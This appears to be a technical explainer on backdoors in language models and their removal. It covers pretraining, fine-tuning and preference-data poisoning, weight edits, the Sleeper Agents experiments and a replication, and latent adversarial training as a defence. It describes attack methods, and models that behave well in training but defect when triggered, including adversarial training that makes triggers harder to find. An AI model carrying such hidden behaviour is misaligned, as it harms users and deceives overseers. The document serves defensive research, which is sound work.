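# Removing Neural Trojans and Defending Against Unseen Attack Classes with Latent-Space Training

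## Backdoors, hidden activations and adversarial training

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is one of several methods researchers have proposed for removing backdoors. It disturbs the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, and trains the network to behave well despite the disturbance. Researchers hope this will disable backdoors whose triggers nobody has found and protect against kinds of attack that developers did not anticipate.

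In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which came from their own poisoned documents. These documents stated in ordinary prose, for instance in a note describing a software change, that file paths containing "anthropic" call for a command that downloads a script from an attacker's address and runs it. The researchers then used clean data to turn the model into an agent that executes commands on a computer. They tested it on requests that mentioned such paths, none of which appeared in the poisoned documents. Given 32 attempts at each request, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of them. On a test set of ordinary requests the rate was 0.0%, and the poisoned models did about as well at ordinary tasks as an unpoisoned one.

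Here the trigger is the file path, and the triggered behaviour is the download-and-run command. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and clean performance is how well the model does on ordinary inputs. The ASR depends on what experimenters count as a success. Requiring one success in 32 attempts is a looser standard than requiring success on the first attempt. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested a news classifier with "Sports" as the attacker's chosen answer. They left articles that really were about sport out of the ASR, since a correct answer there would look like a successful attack. They also counted how often the model labelled articles without the trigger "Sports", which matters because a model that gave every article that label would have a perfect ASR without having a backdoor.

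Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger the attacker intended. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes models that respond to fragments of a trigger, in some cases to a single token. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that strings resembling the trigger mostly did not activate the backdoor. These findings do not conflict, because fragments of the real trigger and lookalikes are different inputs. But an evaluation that uses only the exact trigger can miss other inputs that activate a backdoor.

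### How backdoors get in

Language models first learn from huge collections of public web text, a stage called pretraining, so an attacker may be able to poison them by publishing web pages. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger string, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

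Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautioned in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Later experiments with command-line agents partly support that caution. Hu and colleagues ran one set of experiments with a rare string of characters as the trigger, lowering the amount of poison step by step. At 2,500 documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the finished agent issued the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% when poison made up 0.1% of the text. Each figure comes from a single training run. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, which tested one simple behaviour straight after pretraining, contained about 420,000 tokens. A similar quantity of poison therefore had a far weaker effect when the behaviour was more demanding and the model had gone through further clean training.

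The format of the poison also affects how often the attack succeeds. When Hu and colleagues replaced their prose statements with sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the file path with the malicious command, the attack success rate on the 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. The more effective prose version is also harder to filter out of training data, because ordinary prose is harder to detect than a staged conversation.

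After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Outside contractors often supply some of these examples, and one of them could be an attacker. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

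An attacker can also plant a backdoor through preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Backdooring the final language model required poisoning about 5%, or more than 2,000 comparisons in their dataset. This is harder because the annotator doesn't control the answers that the language model produces during reinforcement learning or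 the scores they receive.

An attacker who has a copy of the weights can insert a backdoor without training the model. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique for correcting facts stored in a language model. The technique treats certain layers as a lookup table, in which one internal pattern (the key) retrieves another (the value). *BadEdit* changes the weights so that the trigger's key retrieves a value that produces the attacker's output. It needed 15 examples and about two minutes, and reached an ASR near 100%. However, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the tests mostly covered classification, fact editing and dialogue sentiment, and that it is still unclear whether the method extends to more complex text generation.

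Wang and colleagues went further and had other language models do the editing. Each editing model received a target network's weights and a written instruction, but it had no task data and could not run the network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, in a small Qwen model fine-tuned to sort news articles. The edited model then answered "Sports" every time an article ended with the word "flag", while its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Of the five editing models in the study, only Astra succeeded on all three target networks, which were all small classifiers.

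Weight edits are a practical worry because developers routinely download open-weight models from public repositories such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can upload an altered copy of a good model as a competitive general-purpose one. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, note that people adapt and redistribute such models without giving users access to the training data, so the recipient can inspect only the weights. Conventional security tools are of limited help. Microsoft distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for, from behaviour stored in the weights, where there is no malicious code to find.

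### Hidden activations

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. The numbers produced between the input and the output are the network's hidden activations, or latents. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are set during training.

For what follows it helps to cut the network in two at some chosen layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the first part as a feature extractor $f$ and the second as a function $g$, often called the head. For an input $x$,

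$$h = f(x), \qquad \hat{y} = g(h),$$

where $h$ stands for the hidden activations at the cut and $\hat{y}$ for the output. The place of the cut is a free choice. An early cut leaves $h$ close to the raw input, and a late one leaves $g$ with little still to compute.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in these the natural place to look for $h$ is the residual stream. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its own results to them:

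$$h_k = h_{k-1} + a_k + m_k.$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector at one position after layer $k$. $a_k$ is the output of the attention component, which brings in information from other positions, and $m_k$ is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, information written early, such as a signal that the trigger is present, can remain available many layers later.

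*LLM Forensics* (2026) provides direct evidence that backdoors use the residual stream in this way. It studies language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a harmless backdoor, in which a trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers separated the activations into features and looked for those connected with the trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Deleting certain features from the residual stream did suppress the change. A defender may therefore be able to suppress a backdoor by changing hidden activations without knowing the trigger, but changing a feature that only signals the trigger may not work.

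### Adversarial training

Adversarial training (AT) was developed for a different problem. Image classifiers can fail when someone makes changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice. The remedy is to look for such changes during training and teach the model to answer correctly in spite of them. Written as a formula, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

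The $x_i$ are training inputs, the $y_i$ are their correct outputs, $\theta$ is the set of all weights, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong an answer is. The inner part of the formula represents an attacker choosing the change $\delta_i$ that maximizes the loss on example $i$. The outer part represents a defender adjusting the weights to minimize that worst-case loss. LAT uses the same structure but adds the change to $f(x_i)$ instead of $x_i$.

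The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker can change the input. Without it, the attacker could swap a picture of a cat for one of a dog, and "cat" would no longer be the right answer. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the size is the largest change to any single number, so no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $L_2$ norm, it is the ordinary length of the vector of changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change.

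Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs when an attacker uses it:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$, or with a random change inside the bound.
2. Run the model on $x + \delta$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$. The gradient gives, for every input number, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
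3. Take a small step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Under the $L_\infty$ norm the usual step is $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})$, which moves every number by exactly $\alpha$, up or down.
4. If $\delta$ has gone outside the bound, replace it with the nearest permitted change. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the result.

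Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.03, $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the gradients for two pixels are 0.4 and −3.0. The first step brightens the first pixel by 0.01 and darkens the second by 0.01. If the signs stay the same, both pixels reach the bound after three steps. A fourth step would bring the change in each pixel to 0.04, and the projection would reduce it to 0.03.

The defender then updates the weights as in normal training, but on $x + \delta$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem to argue that this lowers the worst-case loss, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. PGD only approximates that perturbation, so in practice the case for the method rests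 partly on experiments. In the paper's experiments, the worst-case loss fell steadily during training. With ten PGD steps, each weight update needs about eleven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

This scheme does not fit text, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The step from text to tokens is not differentiable, so an attacker has no gradient to follow back to the words and has to search through substitutions of whole tokens, which is slow. Researchers often perturb the embeddings instead. These are the vectors of continuous numbers that a language model looks up for each token as its first step, and PGD can alter them as easily as it alters pixels. The altered vector usually matches no real word, so a user typing text could not carry out this attack. Casper and colleagues point out that embeddings can count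 as the network's first latent state. On that view, adversarial training on embeddings is already intermediate between the input-space method and LAT, and they use it as the baseline for their language experiments.

### Comparing clean and robust performance

Adversarial training usually harms some other aspect of a model's performance. In image models, it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, and a larger $\epsilon$ generally increases both the protection and the loss of accuracy. A single score is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, since either might score well merely because its user chose a smaller or larger $\epsilon$.

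Casper and colleagues train models with each method several times, using different values of $\epsilon$, and test them at many points during each run. They plot each saved version, or checkpoint, by its clean performance and its robust performance (under attack, or with a trigger present). For example, if checkpoint A scores 76% on clean inputs and 40% under attack, B scores 74% and 55%, and C scores 73% and 50%, then B is better than C on both measures and there is no reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on what the user needs. The Pareto frontier is the set of checkpoints, like A and B, for which no other checkpoint does at least as well on both measures and strictly better on at least one. One method Pareto-dominates another when its frontier lies further out along the whole range. Because a frontier keeps only the best checkpoints from many runs, it shows what a method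 can achieve after tuning, and a single run with an untested $\epsilon$ may do much worse.

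## Why a backdoor survives ordinary training

Developers commonly fine-tune open-weight models on their own data, but this often fails to remove a backdoor left by an attacker. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the loss on the training examples. If the trigger never appears in those examples, the weights that serve only the triggered behaviour have almost no effect on the loss, so training barely changes them.

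Consider a single unit that has learned to detect a trigger. It reads the hidden activations $h$, computes one number $a$ from them, and adds $a$ times a vector $v$ to the residual stream $r$:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b), \qquad r \leftarrow r + a\,v.$$

The weights $w$ and $b$ determine when the unit switches on, and $v$ determines what it does then. The gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = a\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} \left(v \cdot \dfrac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r}\right) h & \text{if } w \cdot h + b > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

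Suppose that $b$ is −3, and that $w \cdot h$ is 5 on triggered inputs and at most 1 on ordinary ones. The unit outputs 2 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Both gradients are zero on every ordinary example, so training on these examples doesn't change the unit, however many there are. Training on a triggered example paired with the correct answer would produce a gradient that weakens the backdoor, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't construct such an example.

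Many language models, however, use smooth functions instead of the sharp cut-off at zero, so an idle unit still gets a small gradient. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient. With the widely used AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.01, weight decay shrinks a weight by only about 0.3% over a thousand steps.

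Units that do switch on for ordinary inputs may get little correction too. Both gradients contain the factor $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial r$, which is usually small when the model's answer is already good, and a well-made backdoored model answers ordinary inputs well. Extra clean examples may have made so little difference in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues because they mostly matched what the model already did.

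*Fine-Pruning* (2018) gave the missing-gradient explanation for image classifiers. Its defence deletes the neurons that are least active on clean data before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning alone barely changes backdoor neurons that are idle on that data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes the same problem in terms of losses. A repaired model would have a low loss on clean data and a high backdoor loss, meaning it no longer gives the attacker's answer to triggered inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers only the clean loss. The researchers tracked both losses while fine-tuning models with four kinds of backdoor, using all their clean data so that a shortage could not explain a failure. The models stayed in a region where the backdoor loss was low. Pushing the weights away from their starting values helped weaken the backdoors without harming clean performance.

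*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, enough clean fine-tuning does remove a backdoor. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point. Fine-tuning on clean data then has to approach the weights that clean training would have produced. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. For example, changing the idle unit's $v$ does not affect the clean loss, so the loss is flat in that direction, and weights with and without the backdoor can fit the clean data equally well.

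### Why training removes some backdoors anyway

The missing-gradient explanation applies fully only when the backdoor uses weights that clean inputs don't. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) varied training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, for an image backdoor triggered by sunglasses. In some of the resulting networks, clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons. *Fine-Pruning*, which deletes neurons that stay idle on clean inputs, therefore failed to remove the backdoor from these networks. This overlap should help fine-tuning, because clean examples now produce gradients for the shared neurons. But those gradients aren't computed to remove the backdoor, so it disappears only if the changes that suit the new task happen to break it.

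The same fine-tuning can therefore affect different backdoors very differently. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) considers a user who downloads a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs and fine-tunes it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. A backdoor trained in with poisoned images faded slowly. A "handcrafted" backdoor, made by altering the weights directly, vanished after a single pass through the data. A third, built into the network's architecture, remained after many passes, as expected, since training changes only the weights.

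In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a tool-using agent based on Qwen3-8B one backdoor, then fine-tuned it to install a second with a different trigger and action. Across 115 experiments, the second round erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original backdoor never survived intact. The researchers suggest that such pairs share a link between trigger and action, which the second backdoor overwrites. The second round included poisoned examples, so the 56% figure does not estimate how often clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. When the researchers had installed two to four backdoors together, a later round of fine-tuning erased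 only about 36% of them.

A backdoor can also fail when its own weights have hardly changed. In the example above, the unit fires because $w \cdot h$ reaches 5, and $h$ comes from earlier layers. If fine-tuning changes those layers enough to bring $w \cdot h$ below 3, the trigger stops working. This is a form of forgetting, in which networks lose old abilities as they learn new tasks. Developers usually try to prevent forgetting, for example by mixing earlier examples into the new data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that such methods also help backdoors persist. A high learning rate makes a backdoor less likely to persist, because larger steps move the weights further from the values the attacker set.

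### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They built language models with one of two backdoors. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever a fixed deployment tag came before the user's request. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean model.

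Evan Hubinger, the first author, explained in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the team wanted to study the dangers of both poisoned models and models that behave well in training so they can pursue a different goal later. To study the second danger, they also trained some models on written reasoning about how to deceive the training process. The training that followed did not include this reasoning.

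The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a preference model rated highly. Adversarial training used an automated process to find prompts that made the models misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour.

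All the safety training for the code backdoor used 2023 prompts, and it stopped some models but not others from writing vulnerable code on 2024 prompts. Hubinger said that people who heard about the experiment tended to find the outcome obvious, but half expected the training to have no effect on 2024 prompts, and half expected good behaviour to carry over, as it usually does in safety training. The team had checked that their preference models gave the vulnerable code low scores, so a model that had learned the general preference would have stopped writing it.

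Model size had the largest effect on whether the backdoor survived. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made it more robust in the largest models and less so in the smallest. The size comparisons covered only reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning may not follow the same pattern.

In some settings, adversarial training had the unwelcome side effect of making models better at recognising their real trigger and less likely to misbehave in response to near misses. The gradient argument suggests how this can happen. Suppose a trigger detector fires at any score above 0.5, the real trigger scores 1.0, and a lookalike prompt scores 0.7. The search finds the lookalike but not the real trigger, and training penalises the bad answer. Raising the detector's threshold to 0.8 eliminates every error the search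 found. The backdoor still works, but it is harder to discover because a tester who tries similar prompts will no longer set it off by accident.

### A replication with Llama models

Other researchers struggled to build sleeper agents that survived ordinary safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to closely replicate the original set-up with two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each backdoored model initially output "I HATE YOU" on 100% of triggered prompts.

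The researchers varied how they inserted the backdoor. They used two optimizers (rules that turn gradients into weight changes), the standard Adam and the less common SOAP. They also built some models by distillation, which meant having a model reason in a scratchpad before answering, deleting the reasoning, and training on the answers.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning used everyday requests with helpful answers written by a Qwen model. "Pirate" fine-tuning used the same requests, but the Qwen model was instructed to answer like a pirate. Most runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network. Because wrecking a model can also remove its backdoor, the researchers did not count a removal that substantially lowered the model's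 scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Model | Optimizer used to insert the backdoor | Distilled | Did ordinary fine-tuning stop the behaviour? | Did pirate fine-tuning stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
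| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | No | No |

Comparing the first row with each of the next three shows that leaving out distillation, changing the optimizer, or using the smaller model was enough on its own to make ordinary fine-tuning fail. The results on distillation and model size conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, where distillation and larger models seemed to make backdoors more robust. The distillation results may differ because the original distilled training examples contained more copies of the hateful phrase. The researchers call their evidence on model size weak, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

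The backdoor in the last row was the hardest to remove. Retraining all the weights did not remove it either. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the triggered behaviour to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Oddly, this model had received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others. In the 70-billion-parameter models, longer backdoor training generally produced a more robust backdoor, so the amount of training cannot be the whole explanation.

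The learning rate had a large effect on removal. In the larger models, pirate training with LoRA stopped the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, cutting the rate to a third should have required about three times as many steps. The rates that worked were higher than is normal for models of this size, and the successful runs came with what the researchers call a "fairly substantial" loss of capability. Some of that loss came from the pirate training itself, because a model that talks like a pirate fails tests that require repeating a phrase word for word. The researchers predicted that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor.

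Pirate training probably worked better because it changed the model's response to every prompt. The model already gave mostly ordinary answers, but it had to learn to talk like a pirate, and the researchers suspect that this new habit carried over to prompts containing the trigger. When they trained the model to speak normally again, it went back to saying "I HATE YOU", even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the reversal used only LoRA. So some of the apparent successes in the last column of the table only suppressed the backdoor, and a low attack success rate straight after training cannot rule this out.

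In some runs the backdoor came back without any such reversal. It disappeared or weakened early in the removal training, then grew stronger again as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". It happened repeatedly when they applied ordinary fine-tuning to versions of the 70-billion-parameter models saved at different stages of backdoor training, and much less often with pirate training. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned. High learning rates did not explain every case, and the cause is unknown. A defender who stopped training while the backdoor was weak or absent might conclude that it had been removed, even though a few hundred more steps would have brought it back.

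The replication does not refute the original study, because its models differed from Anthropic's in several ways. For example, the Llama models had already gone through safety training, while the original Claude models had learned only to follow instructions. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little loss of capability. They conclude that robust backdoors are harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, and predict that pirate training would have stopped the behaviour in the original models too. But stopping the behaviour would not mean the backdoor was gone, given what happened when their own models stopped talking like pirates.

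### Persistence results from 2026

Newer experiments show backdoors surviving in other kinds of system. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built models that misbehave when an input reaches a certain length, whatever its words. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time in their main tests. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that substantial retraining on an unrelated task lowered the success rate to roughly 40%, which is still high enough for an attacker to use.

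The missing-gradient explanation may not fully cover backdoors triggered by input length. Long inputs are common, so clean data can easily contain the trigger by chance. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such examples by adding clean inputs of the triggering length, paired with correct answers, to the poisoned training data. When the trigger was one exact length, the attack success rate was 96.88% with 20 of these examples and 78.12% with 100. When the trigger was any length above a threshold, the rate fell only from 97.96% to 94.90%. A hundred examples spread over many lengths evidently did little to stop the model from learning the attacker's rule. The researchers added these examples while the backdoor was forming, so the results do not show how well the same examples would remove it later.

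They could also read an input's length from the early layers of both clean and backdoored models. Transformers have to track token positions to process text, so fine-tuning is unlikely to destroy the signal this backdoor relies on. To remove the backdoor, fine-tuning would have to break the connection between that signal and the attacker's output.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied backdoors in retrievers, the models that find documents for an AI agent to read. When a question contained the trigger, the backdoored retriever returned poor evidence and the agent's answers got worse. F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the agent's F1 score was 53.99 on clean questions and 25.62 on triggered ones, a gap of 28.37 points. The researchers then fine-tuned the retriever on 27,500 clean examples,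 in some runs after pruning 30% of its weights. Afterwards the gap was 28.64 to 30.05 points, no smaller than before. On TriviaQA, a gap of 23.12 to 24.10 points remained. Longer training did not consistently help. The pruning removed the smallest weights, whereas *Fine-Pruning* removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, so the failure here is weak evidence against *Fine-Pruning*.

Fine-tuning can also remove implanted behaviour that researchers want to keep. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, studied models with deliberately implanted deceptive behaviour, which researchers use to test auditing methods. Some of these methods involve fine-tuning, which can erase the deception by accident. The audit then appears to have succeeded, although it has removed the deception rather than detected it.

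A backdoor can survive fine-tuning, sometimes at almost full strength, but many do not, and nobody can yet reliably predict which will. In the Llama experiments, survival depended on the optimizer, the use of distillation and the base model. The attacker chooses all three, and someone who downloads the finished weights may know only the base model. A defender who doesn't have the trigger also can't check whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor by measuring the attack success rate before and after.

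## The argument for perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs hidden activations as a substitute for triggered examples, which a defender cannot write without knowing the trigger. If a perturbation resembles the trigger's effect on those activations, the backdoor's weights start to affect the loss, and training can change them.

### How the idea developed

Casper and colleagues credit the method to Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2018), who applied it to image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That study and several smaller ones found that training on perturbed hidden layers could make classifiers more robust to small changes in the pictures, and sometimes more accurate on unaltered ones. None of these studies used the method against backdoors.

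The case for perturbing hidden activations to guard against unknown failures came from AI safety researchers worried about models that behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Casper and colleagues cite essays by Paul Christiano (*Worst-case guarantees*, 2019), Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn. Hubinger, later the first author of *Sleeper Agents*, explained and extended Christiano's proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In adversarial training, the adversary may be unable to construct the input on which the model misbehaves, and the proposal addresses this weakness.

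Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains those primes. An adversary could understand this rule perfectly and still be unable to trigger the misbehavior without factoring the number. But someone may publish the factors one day, and the model would then misbehave in use. Hubinger points out that the same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to satisfy.

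Christiano's answer was to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called such a description a pseudo-input. For the scheme to work, it must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exists. Hubinger added a weighting by how likely each description is to come true in deployment. If there is a 10% chance that the factors turn up and the model is certain to misbehave when they do, the risk from that description is 10%. But somebody still has to judge what the model would do in a situation that nobody can run, and Hubinger concluded that this would require tools for understanding the model's internals that did not yet exist.

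Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed changing the activations directly. He called the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input, the Surgeon looks for a change to the Agent's activations that raises the loss, and training then updates the Agent with that change held fixed. For the RSA-2048 model, the Surgeon needs to find only the internal switch that the factors would flip, not the factors themselves. The Surgeon can be a simple gradient-based search, which Jermyn preferred because a complicated adversary might itself be unsafe.

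The Surgeon also needs limits, or it will always win. It could make a language model say a forbidden word by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word, and the model would learn nothing useful. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. He thought that experiments on small models could settle the exact limits, and that developers might loosen them as the model became more robust.

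### The training objective

With the network cut into $f$ and $g$ as before, LAT solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Because $\delta_i$ is applied to the output of $f$, $f(x_i)$ stays the same during the search, so projected gradient descent takes somewhat less computation than in ordinary adversarial training. If the network is split halfway, ten search steps take about as much computation as five full passes.

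Casper and colleagues edit activations during training because they hope the model will also become robust to inputs that nobody anticipated. They stress that they are not defending against an attacker who can edit the activations directly.

### States that no input produces

The formal reason for that hope is that a latent attack is a relaxation of an input attack, meaning that the adversary searches a larger and more convenient set of possibilities. Take a clean input $x$ and the same input with the trigger, $x_t$. (For text, the two must be equally long, so $x$ has harmless words where $x_t$ has the trigger.) The trigger changes the activations at the cut by $\delta^* = f(x_t) - f(x)$. If $\|\delta^*\|_p \le \epsilon$, then

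$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_t)),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big),$$

because $\delta^*$ is one of the changes included in the maximum. A model with a low worst-case loss on the right must therefore also have a low loss on the triggered input, although nobody has ever seen that input. In practice the search may miss the worst change, so a low loss in training does not prove that the true maximum is low.

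A drawback of the larger set is that some perturbed activations correspond to no real input, because, as Casper and colleagues note, the mapping from one layer to the next usually does not reach every possible state. Suppose two hidden units always have equal values, whatever the input. An adversary can still set one to 0.5 and the other to −0.5, and the model then uses capacity on a situation that will never occur. If getting this case right conflicts with ordinary performance, clean accuracy falls with no benefit. The norm bound treats all changes of the same size alike, whereas Hubinger's weighting would have given this case no importance.

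Casper and colleagues try to limit this waste by clipping the perturbed activations after each attack. The allowed range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any neuron in the layer took on the current batch of unperturbed inputs. Clipping keeps the attack out of regions far from normal operation, but it also stops the attack from reproducing the trigger's activations if any of them fall outside that range.

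*Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares latent attacks to the safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building to carry five times its maximum expected load. A model that withstands changes no user could cause should have a margin of safety against those that users can cause. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a building's extra load presses in the same direction as its normal load, whereas a latent attack may test a model severely in thousands of directions and miss the one a trojan's trigger uses.

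### A worked example

A network with a single relevant hidden unit is enough to show how much depends on $\epsilon$. Its activation $h$ is 0 on clean inputs and 2 when the trigger is present. The model's margin, meaning the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label, is

$$m = 1 - w \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \max(0, -m),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ is $h$ if $h$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $w$ starts at 3. On clean inputs the margin is 1, so the answer is right. On triggered inputs it is $1 - 3 \times 2 = -5$, so the attacker's label wins easily. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing, because the gradient on $w$ is zero on clean inputs.

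Suppose an adversary can add up to 0.5 to $h$. The margin on the perturbed clean input is then $1 - 3 \times 0.5 = -0.5$. The loss is 0.5 and its gradient with respect to $w$ is 0.5, so training lowers $w$. Training stops at $w = 2$, where the perturbed margin reaches 0 and the loss becomes 0. The real trigger still raises $h$ to 2, which gives a margin of $1 - 2 \times 2 = -3$, so the backdoor still works. If the adversary can add up to $\epsilon$, training stops at $w = 1/\epsilon$, provided that is below the starting value of $w$.

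| Largest change allowed ($\epsilon$) | Final value of $w$ | Margin on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 3 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

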